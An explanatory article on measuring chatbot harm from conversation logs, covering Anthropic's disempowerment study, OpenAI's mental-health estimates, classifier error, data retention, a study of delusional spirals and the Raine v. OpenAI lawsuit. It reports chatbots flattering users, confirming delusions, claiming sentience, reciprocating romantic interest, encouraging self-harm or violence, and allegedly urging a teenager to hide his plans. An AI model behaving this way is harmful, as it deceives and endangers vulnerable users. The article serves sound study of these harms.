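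To label harm "actualized", meaning that it had actually occurred, Opus had to find evidence in the user's own words. Users in one cluster of about 50 conversations had come to believe in conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance by the police, and appeared to have acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In another cluster of about 50, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to word. Many regretted it at once, and some felt the message did not sound like them.

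The researchers think the two rates of actual harm are probably lower bounds. A person may act on Claude's advice, regret it a month later and never go back to say so. Most users in the conspiracy cluster still held their new beliefs, so they had no regret to express. Opus also analysed each conversation alone, so if a user described the consequences in a new conversation the next day, it could not connect the two. Opus found no cases of actual value judgment distortion, but Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that none occurred.

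"Lower bound" is a reasonable description if most of the cases Opus flagged are real. But a transcript doesn't show whether a user already held the belief before opening Claude, or would have ended the relationship anyway. The 2026 guidance study has the same gap. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

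### Checking the ratings against a person's

To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Random guessing on a four-level scale would come within one level 62.5% of the time, so that second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The 96% also includes any moderate conversations that Opus rated severe, an error that would inflate the 0.076% figure.

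The paper does not report precision or recall for the severe level, which would be the useful measures for judging the severe rate. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that truly have the feature, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. The test conversations were also unlike ordinary ones, because they came from users who had rated a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers deliberately included many that an early classifier had rated severe.

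The researchers tested the screening step on 5,000 conversations, also from users who had left ratings. Haiku threw out about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the published rates are probably a little low. The researchers checked the classifiers for actual harm much less thoroughly, adjusting the instructions until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched the larger dataset for those examples. This is some evidence of good precision, but it does not show how many real cases the classifier missed.

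The results include some classification errors. Among 539 conversations flagged because the user treated the AI as a superior, the second most common type had users instead making the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant. One cluster rated moderately vulnerable consisted of long role-plays about characters in crisis, and only two users mentioned distress of their own, both briefly.

The paper gives a range of 0.045% to 0.052% for signs of an adopted distorted belief, which accounts for chance in sampling but not for mistakes like these. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad understanding of patterns and should not be read as a precise measurement of rates.

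### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The suicide figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 were one of three pairs:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

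OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania is not directly comparable with the 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations. The first is a share of people and the second a share of conversations, and they measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in what users wrote, while Opus rated whether Claude had confirmed a false belief. A user with delusions would count in OpenAI's figure even if the reply did not endorse the delusions, but that conversation should not count in the Claude figure.

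OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies by different models in serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This agreement is modest, since two reviewers who each called half the replies desirable at random would agree half the time. It concerns the quality of the replies, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's classifier recognises psychosis or suicidal intent in users, which these estimates depend on.

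OpenAI had warned that these estimates might change, but its more recent numbers on self-harm come from tests and do not update the estimate of how many users are in danger. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

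### Users, conversations and messages

The share of users who show a warning sign can be several times larger than the share of messages that show it, because most messages from a person in trouble are about other things. OpenAI's two figures for psychosis or mania are consistent if each flagged user sent about one flagged message for every seven messages that an average user sends in a week. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, each flagged user would have sent about five flagged ones. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs and the message figure also includes implicit ones.

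Adding up the weekly shares also does not give a yearly share, because the same person can be counted in several weeks. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would be 0.07%, or 560,000 of 800 million users. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 times as large, about 3.6%, or 29 million users. The true share is somewhere in between, and OpenAI would have to follow the same accounts over the year to find it.

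The three weekly shares also can't be added together because, as OpenAI notes, some users show more than one kind of sign, such as both self-harm and emotional reliance. In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, an article on the news site Futurism, Landymore reported that 2.4 million people a week were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. But 0.15% of the 800 million users he cites is 1.2 million. He may have mistakenly combined the suicide and emotional attachment shares, which total 2.4 million.

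Counting each person once, as Anthropic did in the guidance study, stops a few heavy users from dominating the result, but it hides how much each person used the service. Someone who asked Claude about a divorce every night counts the same as someone who asked once. A drug study that recorded who took a medicine but not the dose would have a similar weakness.

Averages can hide heavy use too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on it and the average were 15 minutes, that 2% would account for about a quarter of all the time spent. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder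 to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. It is hard to credit the reminder without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

### False alarms when the sign is rare

Even a good classifier can overstate a rare sign badly. Suppose that 0.07% of 1 million users truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier has a recall of 90%, so it finds nine in ten of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The result is:

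| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about only 630 of the 1,629 people it flags, a precision of 39%. It flags 0.16% of people, more than twice the 0.07% who actually show signs. False alarms outnumber true cases because there are about 1,400 times as many people without signs as with them, so even a tiny error rate among people without signs produces many false alarms. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the true cases.

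An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example this gives (0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.07%. The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. An analyst who believed the rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1% would get 0.048%, about a third too low. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% closely enough to avoid this error, people would have to review something like 100,000 ordinary users. OpenAI's post does not give the classifier's precision or recall, or say whether the company corrected the published shares for false alarms.

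Counting by user can make the problem worse. If a classifier checks messages one at a time, wrongly flags one in 10,000, and marks a user after a single flag, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 0.5% chance of being marked. That is seven times the true share in the example, and the chance is higher for people who write more. OpenAI may well combine messages more carefully, but its post does not describe how it turns messages into a count of users.

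False alarms also make changes over time look smaller than they are. If the true share in the example doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the flagged share would rise by only about 40%, from 0.16% to 0.23%.

Sharma and colleagues reduced the risk of false alarms by screening conversations first, since both models had to wrongly flag a conversation to produce one. If Opus wrongly rated 0.1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, about 110 of the 1,140 severe cases would be false alarms, which is tolerable. At 0.5%, about 550 would be, or nearly half. That error rate seems plausible, given that Opus and the human labeller disagreed by at least one level on about a quarter of ratings. The researchers suggest that screening may have reduced false alarms but did not measure the effect.

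### Missed cases

An operator estimating how common a warning sign is can correct for missed cases if it knows how many there are. But when a system is meant to warn someone about a particular person in danger, each missed case matters in itself. One way to find missed cases is to create conversations that should trigger the system and see whether it responds.

Testers at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, checked whether ChatGPT's version for teenagers notifies parents of dangerous conversations, as it is supposed to. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

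OpenAI disputes the result. In a reply quoted by The Indian Express, it said that alerts may take hours to become active after parent and teen accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that notifications came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The test does not show that the 0.15% estimate is too low, because the alert system may use a much higher threshold than OpenAI's research classifier. An outsider could use a similar test to check a developer's classifier for missed cases without seeing anyone's private messages.

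### Users liked many of the worrying conversations

The thumbs up or thumbs down that users can give is a chatbot's closest equivalent to a voluntary report. Anthropic keeps this feedback and the conversations it refers to longer than ordinary Claude.ai data, so Sharma and colleagues used it to look for changes over time. They classified more than 500,000 interactions from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

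The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but never reached 10%. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. People discussed personal topics more over the year, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the rise.

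Like drug reports, this feedback comes from people who chose to send it, and their reasons for sending it can change. As models improve, fewer people may give a thumbs down for a wrong answer or broken code, which would make worrying personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. German drug reports rose after the European rule change, which is a reason not to read such a trend as a rise in harm.

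More surprisingly, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and this held across all subjects. Conversations in which users had adopted a distorted belief also got more approval than average, while those showing signs of a regretted action got much less.

These ratings cover whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the pattern makes sense. Someone may be grateful to a chatbot that confirmed their false belief that the police are following them, while someone whose AI-written message ended a relationship knows that something went wrong. Patients who don't recognise a side effect usually don't report it, but chatbot users who don't recognise a harm may rate the conversation highly.

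Developers use this kind of feedback to train models, so training could reward disempowering replies. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how well people are likely to receive them. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. Disempowering replies were about as common among its choices as in the unfiltered set. Unlike users, who apparently liked such replies, the model did not favour them, but it did little to discourage them.

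A company that looked for harm only in conversations with a thumbs down would probably find many of the messages that users regretted sending, but miss most of the users who had come to believe in a conspiracy and thanked Claude for its help.

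## Conversations and facts missing from the logs

An operator can count warning signs only in conversations it still has. It also needs to know which conversations came from the same person, and the text does not always show who that person is or what happened to them. Chat logs have far fewer gaps than collections of voluntary drug reports, but the people at greatest risk may be the most likely to have conversations or facts missing.

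### How long companies keep conversations

The rules for personal accounts appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses that use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends text to a developer's model, have separate terms. These are on OpenAI's developer pages and in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The main rules in 2026 were:

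| Service | Ordinary conversations | Private option | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary chat: up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; chats needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Incognito chat: no use for training | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, 2 years; chats sent with feedback, 5 years; de-identified chats used for training, up to 5 years |
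| Gemini apps | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chat: 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention, for approved customers | Conversations that some functions store until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention, by agreement | Flagged text, 2 years |

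A 30-day limit hardly hinders a simple count, because an operator can run its classifier while the text still exists. The limit matters more for studies of past conversations. Suppose an operator studies a past year's 1 million conversations after users have deleted 100,000 of them. If a warning sign appears in 0.1% of the remaining conversations and 1% of the deleted ones, the operator finds 900 cases and misses 1,000. The true rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the 0.1% it measures. People have obvious reasons to delete a conversation about self-harm or an affair, so such a difference is plausible, but its size is unknown.

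Labels can also outlast the text. Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years but the chats themselves for up to two. Once it deletes a chat, Anthropic cannot check the old score with a better classifier. Until a person deletes their account, Google keeps some information about how often they use Gemini. An operator with such usage information has a denominator, the amount of exposure, for conversations it can no longer read.

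Opting out of training has different effects at different companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the model-improvement setting controls whether the company may train on a user's chats, and the chats stay in the account either way. At Google, turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops training on future chats and cuts their storage to 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback. A study of Gemini conversations from last month would miss nearly everything written by users who had turned the setting off.

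### Businesses that keep their own logs

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a bank's help desk or a companionship app, which may send their messages to OpenAI or Anthropic through an API. Under zero data retention, the model's developer does not keep the messages or replies after responding, with a few exceptions such as images that may show child sexual abuse. The business may have a log, but the developer cannot include those conversations in its own studies.

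Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage on every platform that offered the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to reconcile with their privacy duties, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models.

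Both companies have since turned to storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated checks look for misuse across related interactions and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff can sort real misuse from false alarms. OpenAI could count the alerts in its system, but its staff could not read the text behind them unless a customer shared it, so they could not independently measure how many were false.

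### The court order that stopped ChatGPT's deletions

For a few months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other news companies were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make the company keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

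OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu or customers with zero data retention.

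OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Safety researchers have the same reason to worry about deleted chats, since people may be more likely to delete the conversations that matter to an investigator.

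The two sides then agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) in October. Under the order, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news companies had identified.

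The saved logs may be the fullest record of ChatGPT conversations for those months, but safety researchers cannot use them. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access them, and only to meet legal obligations.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how much conversation data an operator can lose. The news companies allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after The New York Times sued (*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, a repost of a press report). They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs in a way that made them unsearchable (MediaPost, *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*). These are one side's accusations, but if the second is right, a company can store a conversation and still be unable to analyse it. At the start of November 2026 the judge had yet to rule on the main copyright question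 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### One person with several accounts

Even if a company kept every conversation, it would not know how many people had written them. Suppose that 800,000 people have 1 million accounts because 200,000 of them have two, perhaps for work and home. If 2,400 people show a warning sign, each on only one account, the rate is 0.24% of accounts but 0.3% of people. Shared accounts cause the opposite error. If four family members share a login and one of them is in crisis, the company counts one troubled user out of one instead of one out of four. It may also attribute one member's exam revision and another's divorce to the same person.

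The gap left by people using several companies' AIs is probably larger. Someone might discuss insomnia with ChatGPT, a failing marriage with Claude and suicidal thoughts with a companionship app, and no company would have all three conversations. Google lets users import chats from other AI services, but importing is voluntary. Health insurers have much less of this problem because they pay for medicines from every manufacturer.

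Companies also deliberately unlink conversations from users. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. If the user later deletes everything, Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, but nobody can connect them to that person's other conversations.

### Changes too slow for one conversation

The Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately. OpenAI says its existing checks for customers with zero retention work the same way, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI is referring to misuse, such as an attacker spreading a task over many accounts, but the point also applies to a user whose life slowly narrows.

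Suppose someone writes to a chatbot once a day, and the share of conversations that mention friends falls steadily from 80% to 10% over 150 days. No single conversation is alarming, since people often write about other things. An analyst with only the first 30 days of text would expect to find about one fewer mention in the second 15 conversations than in the first 15, a difference that could easily be chance. With all 150 days, the analyst would see about 11 or 12 mentions in the first 15 conversations and two in the last 15.

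If patient records had also been limited to 30 days, they would have included most of the bowel blockages after the RotaShield vaccine but missed most of patients' rofecoxib use before their heart attacks.

The new systems for business customers show that a company can connect conversations without its staff reading them. Anthropic's system looks for signs of stolen passwords and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. A similar program could in principle look for signs that a user is sleeping less each month or has stopped mentioning other people, although it would need to cover much more than 30 days.

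### What the text leaves open

A user might write, "I stopped taking my lithium three weeks ago and I feel wonderful." Lithium treats bipolar disorder, and stopping it suddenly can be dangerous. The user may be a patient, a novelist, a nurse preparing a training exercise, or a daughter repeating what her mother said.

When a log lacks the facts needed to tell whether a user is a patient, even a careful human reader can't be sure. This differs from classifier error, in which the classifier misreads evidence in the log. Checking a classifier against human ratings won't reveal the problem. If the rater and the classifier both misclassify a novelist as a patient, their agreement raises the measured precision.

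Users can also present a real crisis as fiction. Someone who is embarrassed, or who expects the chatbot to refuse, may ask what a character in a story would do. An operator that ignores role-play removes many false alarms but also some real cases, and it cannot tell how many real cases it removed without asking the users.

Chat logs often lack the user's age and diagnosis, and a stated age may be wrong. A doctor treating a patient on a new drug would ask about alcohol, other medicines and earlier episodes, and would record "none" as an answer. In a chat log, someone who doesn't drink looks the same as someone who drinks heavily if neither mentions alcohol.

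A log can contain words that nobody meant to send. Google warns that Gemini may activate by accident when it hears a noise like its wake phrase, and says it treats the recording as a normal request if Gemini responds.

### When a user stops writing

A woman might write to a chatbot almost every evening for four months, mostly about her divorce and poor sleep. One night she writes that she is tired of all of it. The chatbot suggests a helpline, and she never writes to it again. She may have recovered, moved to another company's chatbot, lost interest, gone into hospital or died. The log would be the same in every case because it ends with her last message.

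Some details might help explain why her messages stopped. Loss of interest would be more likely if they had become shorter and rarer over several weeks, and recovery would be more likely if she had written that she was starting therapy. A subscription that keeps renewing is little help, because a bank card can still be charged after its owner has died.

Clinical researchers have a similar problem, which they call loss to follow-up. But a trial lists its participants and schedules their visits, so staff notice when someone does not come. They can telephone, ask the patient's doctor or check death records, and they usually publish how many people they lost. Chatbot users have no scheduled visits, and someone who writes twice a year may be silent for months without having left. The operator therefore has to choose how long a silence counts as a loss, and different cut-offs will give different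 numbers of lost users.

Losing people does the most damage when those who come to harm are more likely to disappear. Suppose an operator follows 1,000 users who showed a warning sign, and 40 of them later come to serious harm:

| | Came to harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still writing | 10 | 690 | 700 |
| Stopped writing | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If the 10 harmed users who are still writing all mention what happened, the operator finds harm in 1.4% of the 700 users it can still observe, while the true rate among all 1,000 is 4%. The operator could instead calculate the best and worst cases, as trial statisticians sometimes do. If none of the 300 silent users came to harm, the rate is 1%, and if all of them did, it is 31%. That range is too wide to be much use. If only 30 users had gone silent, the range would have been 1% to 4%.

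Comparing the 1,000 with similar users who had no warning sign could show whether the 1,000 were more likely to stop writing, but not why. If 300 of the first group stopped and 250 of the second, the extra 50 could be people who recovered or people who died. Telling these apart requires information from outside the log, such as interviews or hospital and death records.

### Should companies close the gaps?

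There is a strong argument for leaving the gaps alone, because nobody can steal or demand a conversation that no longer exists. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, but until the law protects these conversations, a company cannot guarantee that the ones it stores will stay private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for such protection in the form of an "AI privilege", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March Wang told it to produce 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

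A patient who reports a side effect has consented to tell a company or regulator, whereas a chatbot user wanted an answer. The user's conversations also describe partners, children and colleagues who never consented. Some of this material is sensitive by law or professional rule. Anthropic's business customers mentioned drug-safety reports as information that only certain people may see.

Keeping more conversations could also make the logs less accurate, because people who expect strangers to read a conversation may leave out suicidal thoughts or present them as fiction. When users learned in 2025 that OpenAI was saving chats they had deleted, some complained publicly. The software engineer Simon Willison suggested that paying API customers might move to companies whose retention policies a court order could not override.

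Anthropic argues that a company cannot detect the most sophisticated misuse if it checks each interaction separately and then discards it. The same reasoning applies to a person whose beliefs become more delusional over several months. If he used only temporary chats and his family asked more than 30 days later what the chatbot had told him, OpenAI might have nothing left to examine. Outsiders also could not check a company's low reported rate of harm if the company had deleted the text it used to calculate that rate.

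Both arguments have merit, but keeping everyone's conversations for longer would help fairly little in measuring how often people come to harm. Analysts could see slow changes and recheck old labels, but they still would not know whether a user had a second account at another company, whether a story was true or why someone stopped writing. Researchers could probably learn more from a smaller group of users who agreed to have their logs kept and to take a phone call six months later. However, people in crisis may be among the least likely to volunteer.

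## Full transcripts of people who say they were harmed

An investigator can also start with someone who came to harm and read everything that person and the chatbot wrote. The log often covers months of use, and the investigator already knows something about the outcome. But such studies include people because something went wrong, so their logs can't show how often chatbot use ends in harm.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied full transcripts from 19 people who say they were harmed. They use a psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which such beliefs grow, often with the chatbot's encouragement.

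### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and asked them to upload their chats. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Some participants had already spoken to journalists, whose reporting matched the logs.

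The study included only English logs that the researchers could process and that showed evidence of delusions, so it would leave out anyone a chatbot had harmed without such evidence. Only four participants gave their age and sex (three men and one woman, between 30 and 55), so nobody can say how the group differs from chatbot users in general.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must account for many of the messages. Participants used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in 81% of the conversations, although the researchers could not tell which model nine of the participants had used.

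Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Others felt that someone was watching them or that they had supernatural powers. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

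Members of the team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and wrote 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, then cut the list to 28. The labels cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, self-harm and violence, delusional content, and the user's mental health. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message with the three before it and scored how well a label fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most labels and 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

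| Label | How common |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
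| User expresses violent thoughts | 82 messages |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm | 69 messages |

The first, second and fifth rows show three of the six labels for sycophancy. The share of chatbot messages with at least one of the six is given as more than 70% in one passage of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate sycophancy, since good listeners also restate what someone has said.

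### Which messages occurred together

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience. The chatbot claimed sentience at least once in 18 of the 19 logs.

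Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of messages came before long conversations, adjusting for how far into the conversation each message was. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers say such messages could prolong conversations or result from them. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot would presumably write to it at length whatever it answered.

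The chatbot's replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9% (about seven of the 69). When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a mix-up with the 16.7% for discouragement.

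### How far to trust the labels

The researchers checked 560 messages by hand. For each of the 28 labels, they took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten at random, and three people judged each one without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the messages. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.613 among the people, so Gemini agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

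Agreement varied widely between labels. On the label for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, the kappa between Gemini and people was 0.08, barely better than chance, so any finding that rests on that label deserves little weight.

For the two most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85% precision) and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Nobody read the unflagged messages in the same way, so recall is unknown, and users who wrote about suicide in euphemisms may be missing from the count.

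Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics, or to pick out messages for people to read. They say that the labels describe what happened to these participants and cannot be used to distinguish a delusional log from an ordinary one. The team had no diagnoses or medical outcomes to compare with the logs, which often omit part of a person's chatbot use. They nonetheless recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not claim sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. The evidence that such messages cause harm is weaker than this recommendation suggests, though a chatbot's claim to be sentient is misleading whether or not it makes anyone ill.

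### Raine v. OpenAI

Chat logs are also the central evidence in a growing number of lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices, found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended the complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a news alert written from the parents' side, describes this as a change from alleging reckless indifference to alleging intentional misconduct.

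The *First Amended Complaint*, from the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide by late autumn, and was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it by March 2025. It also alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him, offered to help him write a note to his parents, and urged him not to leave a sign of his plans where he hoped someone would find it. According to Fortune (2025), the original complaint said that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

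The complaint also gives figures that it attributes to OpenAI's own systems:

| Item | Number alleged |
|---|---|
| Raine's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Of these, flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | over 20 |

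His last photograph, which showed what he was about to use, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI recorded all these scores at the time or the lawyers later ran the messages through the company's moderation tool, which outside developers can also use. Only scores recorded at the time would show that OpenAI had the warnings while he was alive.

The rise in self-harm messages also has to be compared with the rise in total use. The complaint says that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, while messages with self-harm language rose tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, both grew by a factor of ten, and self-harm took up about the same share of his chats throughout. He was still reading ten times as much of this material each day, which may be what matters for the person. But the numbers fit a boy using ChatGPT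 more for everything at least as well as they fit conversations that were getting steadily darker.

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his history shows the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The complaint quotes a message in which he dates these thoughts to about the age of 11. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged, in a blog post after the lawsuit, that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, the Daily Journal reports.

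Both sides are therefore drawing on the same log. The counts of "more than 100" prompts to seek help and 377 flagged messages can both be correct. Even if every prompt followed a different flagged message, more than 200 flagged messages might not have been followed by one. Each side quotes the passages that support its case, and a reader of the two filings sees only those.

No finding has settled the dispute. San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that five of the eight cases in the motion for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan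 Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product, subject to strict liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

### How drug safety judges a single case

Drug safety specialists judge whether a medicine caused one patient's illness by asking whether the timing fits, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug (a "dechallenge"), whether the problem returned after restarting it (a "rechallenge"), and whether something else could explain the illness.

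The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre sort cases by how likely it is that the drug caused the event. A case is "certain" if the timing is plausible, no other disease or drug can explain the event, the event eased in a plausible way after the patient stopped the drug and, where necessary, giving the drug again (a rechallenge) confirmed the link. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping, with no rechallenge needed. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but another disease or drug could also explain the event. The remaining categories are "unlikely" and two for cases with too little information.

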